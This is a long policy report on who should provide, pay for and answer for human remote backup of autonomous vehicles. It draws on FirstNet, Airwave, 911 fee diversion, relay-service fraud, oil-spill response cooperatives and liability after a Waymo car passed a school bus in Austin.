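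The authority's mandate ends in February 2027, but the AT&T contract runs until 2042. In April 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the mandate to September 2037, which would still leave out the last five years of the contract. The bill would give more control to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that contains the authority. An official appointed by the NTIA's head would manage the authority's staff, and Congress would get annual reports on security and adoption, according to Route Fifty's *House committee approves FirstNet reauthorization* (2026). AT&T would have to tell the authority about an outage within 30 minutes.

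The bill would also give the leaders of two congressional committees the right to see the contract within seven days of asking, according to the National Association of Counties' *House Passes FirstNet Reauthorization Bill*. Strikingly, Congress needs a new law for this 14 years after it created the authority.

The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, opposes the shift of control. It argues that a board that includes emergency workers should make the decisions, and it wants Congress to renew the authority without changes. The National League of Cities supports the House bill and helped persuade its sponsors to leave some everyday functions with the board. Mollenkamp reported that, as of 12 November, the Senate had neither taken up the bill nor introduced its own, although senators were discussing one.

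The disagreement is partly about who is more likely to neglect the public. Police and fire chiefs know when a network fails them, but they may be reluctant to embarrass a service they rely on. NTIA officials are more removed from AT&T, but also from the emergencies in which the network is used. The House bill tries to get some experience and some distance by reserving five board seats for people with public safety backgrounds, up from three, while moving most of the power elsewhere.

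### Who would write a backup interface, and who would win the contract?

Any committee that writes a standard interface for human backup will need Waymo's engineers, because they have the most experience with requests for help. Even acting in good faith, they would naturally start from what Waymo's cars already do. If the standard required every vehicle to accept a path that an assistant draws, Waymo would have to change very little, while Motional, whose cars send their own plans for approval, might have to rebuild part of its software.

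Before the committee votes, it could ask what each company would have to change. If the largest company never has to change anything, the others should probably object. The committee could also refuse to finish any part of the standard until two companies had built it separately and made their versions work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a similar rule for its highest grade of standard. Such a rule would slow the work, although Project 25 was slow even without one.

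A robotaxi company could also capture the system by winning the contract to run it. Airwave went from 70 interested companies to one bidder in less than two years, and a city looking for trained remote assistants might find that only a robotaxi company could supply them quickly. If Waymo won, it would decide how soon its competitors' cars got help and would learn where they got stuck. A city could bar fleet operators from bidding, but it would then have to choose among much less experienced providers.

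A provider that is independent when it wins the contract may later lose that independence. Motorola bought Airwave 16 years after the original contract, and a robotaxi company could similarly buy a backup provider after it had signed up half the industry. A contract should therefore let the customer leave without penalty if the provider's ownership changes.

A supplier can also expand from one part of a system into others. Motorola Solutions' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to investors, lists the $240 million purchase in 2025 of a company that makes 911 software. In March 2026 Motorola Solutions bought a company that records emergency calls and radio traffic, and another whose AI handles non-emergency calls for dispatch centres. A city may find it convenient to buy all of this from one company and then add robot backup, but each addition makes the others harder to replace.

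A backup supplier should still be easier to replace than Airwave was. A competitor to Airwave had to cover the whole of Great Britain with radio signals. A new advice centre needs offices, network connections and trained people, and it can use existing mobile networks. With a common interface, a competitor could probably be ready in months.

Companies that join a shared backup service voluntarily can each leave it, as emergency services can leave FirstNet. If a city made its service compulsory, companies would have to stay even if it responded poorly to requests for help. A city that wants every deployer covered could instead require backup that meets a standard and let each deployer choose where to get it.

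### Private backup could also protect the largest company

Leaving each company to provide its own backup avoids a shared monopoly but favours the biggest fleet. By the staffing rule used earlier for pooled assistants, a company with enough requests to keep 100 assistants busy on average needs 120 on duty, while a company with enough for four needs eight. The small company pays for two assistants per busy assistant, compared with 1.2 for the large company. The large company also collects more recordings of unusual problems, which can help it improve its software and further reduce its requests.

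Safety rules can widen the gap. Suppose a state required every robotaxi company to keep at least 20 assistants on duty at all times. Waymo had about 70 on duty in February 2026, so it would not have to hire anyone. A newcomer with 30 cars would need about 84 full-time employees to meet the requirement. Waymo could support the rule for good safety reasons and also benefit from it, since the rule is the kind of barrier Stigler expected established companies to like. A requirement that grows with the fleet, or a test of how fast the company answers, would do less harm to newcomers.

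A dominant company may also become hard to discipline, because suspending it would strand many passengers. Regulators can still act against a market leader, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. But Waymo kept running on city streets, and banning the whole service would be a much harder decision in a city that had come to depend on it.

A small backup pool would let newcomers share spare staff, which would reduce the largest company's advantage. Members could become locked in to the pool, but because several of them could object to its prices, it would find it harder to charge high prices than Motorola did with the Home Office.

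### Which remedies would work?

Short contracts are a popular answer to lock-in, but they can make it worse if switching is expensive. Suppose it would cost a city $6 million to move to a new provider, mainly to connect the vehicles, train the staff and run both services for a while. If the city compares providers only over the next contract, its current provider can charge up to $6 million more than a competitor over that period before the city gains by leaving. With switching cost *S* and a contract of *T* years, the most it can overcharge per year is:

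*S* / *T*

| Cost of switching | Two-year contracts | Six-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | $3 million a year | $1 million a year |
| $1 million | $0.5 million a year | About $0.17 million a year |

The short contract looks worse in both rows because the provider can use its advantage at every renewal. In practice, though, a competitor might offer a discount to win the city's business, and a six-year price can become badly out of date if better software halves the number of requests. Short contracts therefore make sense for backup only once switching is cheap. Cutting the switching cost from $6 million to $1 million matters more than the length of the contract.

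Data portability is one way to make changing providers easier. The customer should be able to take its records of past requests, the settings for each vehicle and the training material for assistants in a format that another provider can use. The contract should also fix the price of any equipment or software that changes hands, perhaps as the original cost minus wear, rather than rely on "fair market value", which did not help the Home Office. The new provider needs time to practise before it takes over, so the old one should have to cooperate for a set period at a set price. The contract can specify these terms while there are still other bidders.

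Compliance tests also cut switching costs if they test the right thing. Project 25's testing programme began with the signal between radios, while the link between networks remained the harder problem. A backup test should connect one provider's workstation to two makers' vehicles, then do the same with a second provider. An independent laboratory should run it, and buyers should see the failures as well as the passes. Any public money for equipment should wait for the results, given the problems that followed when American grants were made before the standard was ready. Waiting could delay useful equipment, so an agency with an urgent need might buy a cheap temporary connection, as some police forces did with gateways.

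Price control works when the customer has no other supplier, but it tends to come late. Airwave's original term ended in 2019 and the cap began in August 2023. The delay cost the emergency services almost £200 million a year, or roughly £700 million in total, which led to the current claim for damages. A cap also needs a regulator that can find out the supplier's true costs, which the Home Office could not do as a customer. A backup contract should require the provider to open its accounts from the first day and include a formula for the price of any extension. A cap set too low could lead the provider to spend less on staff, so the cap would also need a minimum standard for answering times.

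Keeping the operator separate from the regulator also helps. If one city agency ran the backup centre and also issued permits to robotaxi companies, it would have to investigate its own staff whenever a bad answer caused a crash. The companies might hesitate to complain about slow service to the office that decides whether they can operate. In the radio cases, the useful criticism came from bodies that did not run or buy the service. The CMA cut Airwave's price after the Home Office had failed to, and an inspector general reported on FirstNet despite interference from officials at the body that oversaw it.

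Separating the regulator from the backup provider costs money, and a town with 20 delivery robots can't support two expert agencies. A state could regulate backup for all its towns, while each town or company chose its own provider. The state would still need regulators who understood the systems, and many of them would have worked for the companies they regulated. But it could at least collect its own evidence, by counting stopped vehicles and running surprise tests, instead of relying on the figures companies chose to release.

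## Who should pay for backup, and how?

Independent regulators and reserve staff cost money. Deployers now pay for their own assistants and crews, while the public pays whenever a police officer, firefighter or dispatcher has to deal with a car before the deployer's staff do.

### What the public pays now

Most of the records give the number of incidents and minutes, and few give the cost. San Francisco's transport agency received so many complaints about stopped robotaxis from mid-2024 that it created a separate category for them. Since then, calls from its traffic centre to Waymo have averaged about 20 minutes, according to records obtained by the magazine Fast Company and summarised in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). The dispatcher left on hold during the December 2025 blackout was on the line for 53 minutes. People had to retrieve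 at least 63 cars by hand, and SFCTA reports that first responders moved at least two of them.

Other agencies have had similar incidents. In August 2025 a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. San Francisco's fire department has 31 internal reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who woke up in a robotaxi to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

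The wages involved are probably small. If each of the 31 calls that San Francisco's dispatchers made to Waymo during the blackout had lasted 53 minutes, they would have taken about 27 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that is $2,700. This figure leaves out the more serious harm, which was the delay to other people, including 40 minutes for an ambulance.

In July 2026, San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan said she was working on a "cost recovery fee" for cases in which an autonomous vehicle causes a false emergency report or gets in the way of an emergency response, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The city attorney was drafting the legislation, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect later that year. The Voice (2026) reported that she also wanted a full account of how the vehicles had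 affected emergencies, which would be useful with or without the fee. The city would be fair to recover its staff costs, but a bill for a few thousand dollars would not persuade a large company to keep more assistants on duty.

San Francisco already fines Waymo when its cars park illegally. From January 2025 to mid-July 2026, Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets worth $957,008, or about $115 each, according to Electrek (2026). The most common offence was stopping in spaces reserved for buses and other specific vehicles. Tickets rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, with almost as many again in the first six and a half months of 2026. The fleet was also growing fast, so these totals don't show whether the fines reduced violations per car. But a company might reasonably treat fines of about $115 as a cost of picking up passengers.

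### California's new penalties

California's SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will move more of the field response to the companies when its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, made the cities' case for the bill, arguing that existing law did not require companies to send anyone when their vehicles crashed or blocked a road, so local crews might have to do the work. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the provisions in full.

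A company will then have to send a local incident technician immediately when one of its vehicles gets stuck and blocks traffic, or when emergency officials ask for one. The technician must be able to drive or tow the vehicle away. The company can employ its own technicians or hire a contractor that either has at least 50 of them or relies on towing firms already working with the police or transport agencies. Several deployers could share one contractor's field staff, although the 50-person minimum will make it harder for a new contractor to start small.

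A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to meet these duties. It can also seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. The city or county that sues keeps the money, but this is not quite cost recovery, because it has to go to court and the judge sets the amount according to the harm and whether the problem was repeated. The $10,000 penalty would not apply to a car that blocks a fire engine for 25 minutes. The 30 minutes might also start late, because a dispatcher who spends 53 minutes on hold has arguably not yet requested a technician.

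The penalties' effect on staffing is hard to predict. Suppose a blackout like San Francisco's happened under the new law. If a court imposed $5,000 for each of the 63 cars that people had to retrieve, the total would be $315,000. If it counted all 1,593 stops as separate failures, the total would be almost $8 million. Keeping 20 extra assistants on duty all year would cost about $8.8 million at the invented rate of $50 an hour used earlier. A company that expected one such blackout a year would save money by paying the smaller penalty and not hiring the extra assistants. It might still hire them to protect its permit or reputation, or it might find a cheaper way to avoid the stops, as Waymo did by sending its cars information about power failures.

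The law also requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request, except when the mobile network fails. Read literally, that would make companies pay for enough reserve staff to cover the worst hour of the year. A separate clause requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions, but each company sets that number in its own planning.

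The public will still pay for some training. The state's police training commission can charge companies for reviewing the instructions they provide on taking manual control of a vehicle. It must also create a voluntary course for police officers, but the law provides no fee to cover creating the course or the hours officers spend taking it.

### Five ways to raise the money

A shared service could get its money in at least five ways.

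| Model | Who pays | What it rewards | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | All taxpayers | Using public help instead of hiring staff | Deployers send too many requests, and the budget competes with schools and hospitals |
| Levy per vehicle or agent | Deployers, by the size of their fleets | Running fewer machines and using each one more | Careful companies subsidise careless ones |
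| Charge per request | Deployers, by use | Reducing requests | Machines may not ask when they should, and income falls on quiet days |
| Insurance-like pool | Deployers, by expected risk | Whatever lowers the premium | One event produces claims from every member, and newcomers have no record on which to base a premium |
| Cooperative dues | Members, by a formula they agree on | Depends on the formula | Large members may write the formula, and companies outside may rely on the members' reserve |

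The one real advantage of paying for backup through general taxation is that nobody hesitates to ask for help because of the price. That is a good reason to pay for ambulances this way, but a weaker reason to pay for human help in getting a robotaxi past traffic cones, since the company that deploys it collects the fare.

An insurance-like pool works best for expenses it can reimburse afterwards, such as a tow or repairs to a damaged fire engine. If a blackout causes a thousand requests at 5 p.m., reimbursement the following month won't help handle them. The pool would have to hire reserve staff in advance, and it would then need most of the same rules as a cooperative.

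### What a charge per request changes

Suppose a company's fleet makes 1,000 requests a day, and each costs the backup service $4 to answer. The company could halve that number by spending $1,200 a day on better software.

Suppose an operator makes 1,000 backup requests a day and could cut them to 500 with software that costs $1,200 a day. Under a flat levy, it pays the same amount for backup either way, so it has no financial reason to buy the software. Under a charge of $4 per request, the software would save it $2,000 a day on backup. That leaves the operator $800 a day better off after paying for the software, so it goes ahead.

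| | Flat levy | Charge of $4 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Backup bill with 1,000 requests | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Backup bill with 500 requests | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of better software | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Company's gain from improving | −$1,200 | $800 |

The charge does not have to cover the whole cost to have this effect. With a charge of *p* dollars, the company saves 500*p*, so the improvement pays whenever:

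500*p* > 1,200

Any charge above $2.40 is therefore enough.

A cooperative that divides its costs by fleet size has much the same weakness as a levy. If the company above owns a tenth of the members' vehicles, and dues fall when the centre's costs fall, it gets back only $200 of the $2,000 it saves the group. A $1,200 improvement would pay for itself only if the company owned more than 60 per cent of the vehicles. Basing dues on the number of requests would solve this, though a company with immature software might then refuse to join.

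Halving the requests may save the centre less than the $2,000 the example assumes, because a centre has to pay people to wait as well as to answer. Suppose $2.50 of the $4 pays for reserve staff who would be on duty anyway. Cutting 500 requests then saves the centre only $750 a day, but the $4 charge leads the company to spend $1,200 on cutting them. A better tariff would charge $2,500 a day for the reserve and $1.50 for each request. The company would then make only those improvements that cost less than they saved. The fixed charge would also keep the reserve funded on quiet days.

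### When machines learn not to ask

A charge can also lead a company to reduce requests in the wrong way. Suppose that instead of improving its software, the company changes a setting so that its cars more often act on their own best guess. The change costs nothing and removes the same 500 requests, so it saves $2,000 a day in charges. Suppose also that one guess in 10,000 causes a crash, and that a crash costs $50,000 on average. The expected damage is:

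500 × 1/10,000 × $50,000 = $2,500 a day

Society as a whole is at least $500 a day worse off, but the company still gains if it pays for less than 80 per cent of the damage. Liability law should make it pay for crashes it causes, but it pays nothing for near misses or for delaying a bus full of other people.

A company that employs its own assistants faces a similar temptation, because every request uses time it pays for. Shared backup would make the problem worse if it charged more for a request than an extra one costs in-house. The temptation would stay smaller if the charge covered only the cost of answering and the reserve were paid for separately.

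Chan's proposed fee for false emergency reports could delay help for passengers who need it. An assistant who sees a motionless passenger on camera often can't tell whether he is asleep or has had a stroke. If the city charged for every visit to a sleeping passenger, a company might tell its staff to wait longer before calling 911. Charging only for repeated false calls that the company could have prevented, for example with a louder alarm at the end of the ride, would be safer. As with crash calls from cars, a high rate of false reports may be worth accepting when missing a real emergency could kill someone.

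The city could also charge for each minute a car blocks a lane and make requests for help free. A company would then want its cars to ask early, before they got stuck. But Koopman's warning about counting requests applies here too, since a car might keep moving when it should stop. Whichever event the city charges for, it would have to check some of the cases in which the car neither stopped nor asked. The vehicles record these cases, so an inspector could review a random sample for moments when a person's answer would have changed what the car did.

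### 911 fees

Americans pay for much of their 911 service through a fee, usually charged monthly on each phone line. A customer who never dials 911 pays as much as one who calls every week. That makes sense for people, because nobody should have to think about money in an emergency.

States and other jurisdictions collected about $4.03 billion this way in 2023, according to the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024). The FCC found that New York, New Jersey and local governments in Nevada diverted $215.7 million, or 5.35 per cent of the total, to other uses. Some of the money went to other public safety programmes. New York and New Jersey also spent part of it on things unrelated to public safety, or did not specify how they spent it.

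Diversion was worse in 2017, when six states and one territory diverted almost $285 million, about 9.7 per cent of what all the states collected, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Issues Annual Report on State 911 Fees* (2018). In 2020 Congress told the FCC to define acceptable uses, and the rules took effect in October 2021. Annual publicity and clearer rules may have helped, but we can't tell how much from these two years alone. A levy on robots would also need acceptable uses defined from the start. If the law allowed any spending on "public safety", a city could buy police cars and still have no one to answer a call about a stranded robotaxi.

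A levy also needs auditing. Eight states, the District of Columbia and Guam told the FCC that they had no power to audit whether phone companies had handed over the right amount. Of the 44 states and jurisdictions that had this power, only 14 used it in 2023. Vehicles are easier to count than phone lines because they have registration numbers, but a city would still need to know how many operated there. A levy on software agents would be even harder to audit, because one company could count its system as one agent and another could count the same system as a hundred.

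Even a levy that reaches the right account may be too small. Many states told the FCC that underfunding made it harder to staff dispatch centres and delayed new equipment. Congress has not provided the roughly $15 billion needed for the national upgrade to Next Generation 911. States and other jurisdictions reported spending about $532.5 million on it in 2023, and at that rate $15 billion would take about 28 years to spend. The comparison is rough because some of the yearly spending keeps existing networks running. Stopping all diversion would recover $215.7 million a year, which would take about 70 years to add up to $15 billion.

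The gap results partly from how the fee works. A monthly charge suits a steady expense such as dispatchers' wages, but a new network needs a lot of money within a few years. A shared backup centre would have the same problem, because it would have to build its connections and train its staff before many vehicles had joined. Its founders could lend the money, or a government could pay for the first version of the interface and leave the daily costs to the deployers. Relying on a contractor's payments, as FirstNet's overseer does, would bring back the risk of capture.

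### Relay calls for deaf people

Another American fund pays private companies by the minute to help people make phone calls. A deaf person who uses sign language can video-call an interpreter, who phones a hearing person and speaks for the caller. Other relay services use text. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires relay services, and the FCC oversees the fund. Telecoms companies contribute a share of their revenue to it. Several relay companies compete for users, who pay nothing extra.

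The arrangement has many advantages as a model for backup. Users can choose a provider, new companies can enter if the FCC certifies them, and the FCC can set standards for how quickly interpreters answer. But callers don't pay and providers earn more the longer a call lasts, so neither has a financial reason to keep calls short.

Some companies went much further than long calls. In November 2009 the Justice Department announced charges against 26 people over schemes to steal millions of dollars from the video relay programme, which then paid about $390 an hour. The schemes included paying people to make unnecessary calls, such as calls to recorded programmes. Several defendants later pleaded guilty.

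A second case concerned a text relay service that AT&T ran, for which the fund paid about $1.30 a minute. In 2012 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit alleging that up to 95 per cent of the service's calls came from fraudsters abroad, who used it to place orders with stolen credit cards. The government said AT&T had adopted a weak method of checking who its users were because it feared losing call volume. AT&T said it had followed the FCC's rules, and it later settled. The FCC has since tightened the rules on who can bill the fund and introduced a central register of video relay users.

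A fund that paid robot backup providers by the minute would invite similar fraud, and machines would make it easier to commit. A dishonest deployer could have its robots request help all night and split the payments with the provider. Even an honest provider would earn more from slow assistants than from quick ones. Paying a fixed price for each solved problem would remove the reward for slowness but might encourage providers to rush or avoid the hardest requests.

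Requests from robots are easier to verify than relay calls, because relay interpreters have to keep their calls confidential, which makes it difficult to check whether a conversation was real. A backup centre could check each request against the vehicle's record of where it was and what blocked it, although that would not help if the deployer had forged the record. The simplest protection against fake requests is for the deployer to pay the provider directly, because a company billed for 10,000 minutes has good reason to ask what they were for.

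### Oil-spill cooperatives

Paying for a reserve is especially hard for oil companies because a large spill may need hundreds of boats and trained people within days, but years can pass without one. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act requires the operators of tankers and many oil facilities to plan for a worst-case spill and to arrange in advance for private companies to respond.

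An operator can choose its responder, and many use cooperatives or similar non-profit bodies. The largest in the United States, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, gets much of its money from an industry association whose members pay dues based on how much oil they handle. The dues keep boats, equipment and staff on standby, and a company that has a spill pays for the response. This is close to the tariff with a fixed part and a charge for use. The legal duty matters as much as the dues, because without it a company could avoid paying and hope that its competitors' boats would come anyway.

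The system's biggest test came in 2010, when BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had told regulators that its contractors could remove more than 490,000 barrels of oil a day. The government later estimated that 4.9 million barrels had escaped and that skimming boats had collected about 3 per cent of the oil, or roughly 150,000 barrels. That total is less than a third of what BP had said its contractors could remove in a day.

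Some of the difference was unavoidable, because much of the oil never formed slicks thick enough to skim. But the planning figure was calculated from how fast the equipment could pump, and it did not predict how much oil the boats would find. A robot cooperative could make the same mistake by counting the assistants on its staff list. That count would be a poor measure of how many requests they could answer during a real blackout, when some would be asleep, some would not know the vehicles involved, and the network might be down. Before members agree on dues, they would need to see the reserve handle a surprise exercise with hundreds of simulated cars.

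The 1990 act also activated an older federal trust fund for oil spills, financed largely by a tax of a few cents on each barrel. If the company responsible is slow or unknown, the Coast Guard can draw on the fund at once and recover the money from the company later. A city could do the same on a small scale. An annual levy of $100 on each of 1,000 robotaxis would raise $100,000 a year for towing and overtime on the day of an emergency. The city could then bill the company whose cars caused the problem and return the money to the fund.

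## Who is accountable when backup fails?

A city can bill or sue whoever caused a problem only if it knows who that was. This is usually easy to establish when one company makes the software, runs the car and manages the assistants. A mistake in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 is a good case for judging how much harder it would be if a shared centre had answered the car's query.

### The school bus in Austin

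NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the fullest account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a street with no central divider, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

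The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past with the stop arms still out, and so did the car behind it, bringing the total to six vehicles. There was no crash.

The software had stopped correctly, but the human assistant told it to continue. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the assistant did no worse than most of the drivers on the street. But the assistant had only one question to answer and didn't have to watch the whole road, as those drivers did.

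The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw out-of-date video because of a slow connection. Neither looks likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo has one of its two American centres, and a delay of a fraction of a second can't explain an answer that was still wrong when the car drove past. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. The NTSB had not published a probable cause by September 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 or early 2028. The board is also investigating a Waymo car that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

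Waymo's software had also mishandled school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the software of 3,067 vehicles and said it had finished by mid-November 2025, two months before the assistant's mistake.

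On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and police can issue a citation only after somebody reports a violation.

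Waymo can't use a software update to correct a human assistant who gives the wrong answer. It would have to change something else, such as the wording of the question, the picture on the assistant's screen or the number of people who must agree before a car passes a bus.

### Who could have been answerable

If the car had hit a child, the family could in principle have sued the assistant for negligence. Most lawyers would also sue the employer, because an assistant can't pay a large award and American law generally makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work.

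The assistant is more likely to answer to the employer. In the letters collected with Interiano's, Waymo says it instantly decertifies an assistant who makes a mistake and requires retraining before they return to live work. That protects the public from a careless person, but if the cause was a bad camera angle, the next assistant will probably make the same mistake. Aurora says it investigates how an error occurred and may change its tools as a result, which seems a better response in such a case.

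The software maker chose to ask a yes-or-no question and to let a single "No" release a car that had already stopped. Passing a bus that is loading could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily delays the car by a few seconds, so a more cautious design might have required a second opinion. A family could argue that the lack of one was a product defect.

The deployer is the easiest party to hold accountable. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, wherever its staff are. Police in Austin and Atlanta issued their school-bus citations to the company, according to Education Week (2026).

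In Austin, Waymo made the software, ran the car and was responsible for the backup, so the school district didn't have to work out which part had failed before complaining. This is an advantage of proprietary backup, and a shared service would need a substitute for it.

### If the assistant worked for a shared centre

Suppose instead that one company made the software, a second ran the fleet and a shared centre employed the assistant. All three could then be partly right in blaming someone else. The fleet operator would blame the centre for the wrong answer. The centre might reply that the car had sent a dark or badly framed picture. The software maker could say that its product had stopped for the bus and moved only because a person told it to.

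The dispute could cost the injured family money. Suppose a court sets the damages at $2 million and finds the centre 50 per cent responsible, the deployer 30 per cent and the software maker 20 per cent. In Texas, a defendant generally has to cover the others' shares only if it was more than half to blame, and nobody here was. If the centre has $400,000 of insurance and no other money, the family gets:

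$600,000 + $400,000 + $400,000 = $1.4 million

The deployer pays the first amount, the software maker the second and the centre the third. The family loses $600,000 because the deployer chose a poorly insured supplier. If one company had filled all three roles, it would have owed the full $2 million. American law usually doesn't make the deployer pay for the centre's mistakes, because a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence.

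A contract can only partly solve this. The deployer and the centre can agree on who reimburses whom and how much insurance the centre must carry. But the family did not sign the contract and usually couldn't enforce it.

A statute could go further by making the deployer liable for any advice its vehicle acts on, whoever gave it. The family would then claim the whole amount from the deployer, which could try to recover part of it from the centre. This would also give deployers a reason to check a centre's training and insurance before signing up.

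A reasonable compromise would be to cap the amount that the deployer can recover from a centre, except when the centre has been reckless. At the invented price of $4 per request used earlier, a $2 million award would equal a centre's income from 500,000 requests. A centre facing unlimited claims might refuse the hardest questions, where human help is most needed. With no liability at all, it would have less reason to be careful.

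Whichever rule applies, the outcome of a dispute between the deployer and the centre will depend on what the assistant saw. Aurora records each session from the moment an assistant opens the tool. May Mobility records its assistants' screens but does not keep the raw data it streams to them after a session ends. A shared centre should store what appeared on the assistant's screen, the question, the reply and the time of each. The deployer should hold a copy that neither side can change.

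Crash recorders won't do this job. California requires driverless cars to save their sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision, but a similar rule wouldn't have covered the Austin incident, because the car didn't collide with anything. The bus had stop-arm cameras, which photograph vehicles that fail to stop, but few other vehicles or junctions have anything similar.

Each of the five arrangements would raise a different difficulty for an injured person.

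| Arrangement | Whom the injured person would probably sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary service | Deployer | The deployer holds nearly all the evidence |
| Proprietary service under public rules | Deployer | It may argue that it followed the rules |
| Competing providers behind a shared interface | Deployer and provider | Each blames the other's data or answer |
| Industry cooperative | Deployer and cooperative | The cooperative may have little money, and its members may resent paying for one another's crashes |
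| Public operator | Deployer and public agency | The law may shield the agency |

### Why a public centre may be hard to sue

Early one morning in March 1975, two men broke into a house in Washington, D.C., and attacked a woman. Two other women upstairs heard her screams and phoned the police. The dispatcher gave the call too low a priority, and the officers who came left after nobody answered the door. The women phoned again and were told help was coming, but the dispatcher never sent anyone. Believing the police were in the house, the two women called out to their housemate, and the attackers found them. The men held all three women for 14 hours and raped, robbed and beat them.

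In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), the city's highest court ruled by four votes to three that the women could not sue over the failure of the police to help them. It applied the public-duty doctrine, under which a city owes police protection to the public as a whole and owes a legal duty to a particular person only if the two have a special relationship. The court held that the phone calls and promises of help did not create one. Defenders of the doctrine argue that a city has too few officers to answer every call at once, and that juries should not decide afterwards how it should have divided them.

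Other states have been less strict. In New York, a 911 operator promised a woman that help would come right away but sent the police to the wrong street, and an intruder killed her. The state's highest court upheld the damages in *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983) because she had relied on the promise. Illinois abolished the doctrine in *Coleman v. East Joliet Fire Protection District* (2016). In that case, a woman died after she told a 911 operator that she could not breathe and the operator transferred her to a second dispatch centre without passing this on.

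Even without the doctrine, statutes often protect dispatch centres. Illinois still requires proof of wilful and wanton conduct, which is much harder to show than an ordinary mistake, and many states have similar laws for 911 services.

A public backup centre might not get all of this protection. *Warren* concerned a failure to stop somebody else's crime, whereas an assistant who tells a car to drive past a school bus helps to create the danger, so a court might well decide that the doctrine doesn't apply. Even then, a statute could limit what the centre owes. Texas caps most injury claims against a city at $250,000 per person, where it allows the claim at all. If Austin had run the centre in the example above, the city would have owed at most $250,000 of its $1 million share, and the family would have received at most $1.25 million in total.

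But a public centre would be easier to inspect. Journalists could ask for its records, the city council could question its managers, and a public auditor could compare its answers with the video. Companies would probably ask the city to withhold some of this material as commercial information, and public-records laws often allow this, but a public agency could hardly refuse to say how many requests for help it had answered.

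A city that wants these benefits could waive its immunity for wrong answers, which would expose taxpayers to large claims. Keeping the deployer fully liable by statute, even when a city employee gave the advice, would cost the city less and be simpler for the injured person. Deployers would object to paying for the mistakes of staff they can't dismiss, and their objection would be fair if the city made its service compulsory.

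### Germany, Britain and California

These three jurisdictions have gone further than most in deciding who is responsible for a vehicle with nobody at the wheel.

| | Who is mainly responsible | What the law requires of human backup | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper | A technical supervisor, whom the keeper must insure | Act in force since July 2021, detailed regulation since July 2022 |
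| Britain | A company authorised for the driving system and a licensed operator | The operator must detect and deal with problems during journeys | Act passed in May 2024; in 2025 the government aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 |
| California | The manufacturer of the driving system | Trained and licensed assistants, and a staffed line for emergency services | Adopted on 28 April 2026; the emergency line has been compulsory since 1 July 2026 |

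German law is the most favourable to an injured person. A vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries the vehicle causes even if nobody was careless, up to €10 million per accident for an autonomous vehicle. The family of an injured child would not have to prove whether the fault lay in the picture the supervisor received or the answer the supervisor gave. The keeper could then claim against the supervisor, the supervisor's employer or the manufacturer. Keepers must also make sure someone carries out the technical supervision, so they remain responsible even if they hire an outside centre. A shared centre would fit into this system fairly easily, apart from the training rules.

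Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers more than robotaxis, so it distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take over the driving, from journeys without one. A journey without one needs a licensed operator. An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the same company can hold both roles. The Austin mistake would be hard to assign to either role, because the operator's assistant gave the wrong answer to a query from the authorised company's software, which then acted on it.

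That would matter less to the victim than to the companies, because under a British law from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Many details, including what an operator must do to get a licence, depend on later regulations.

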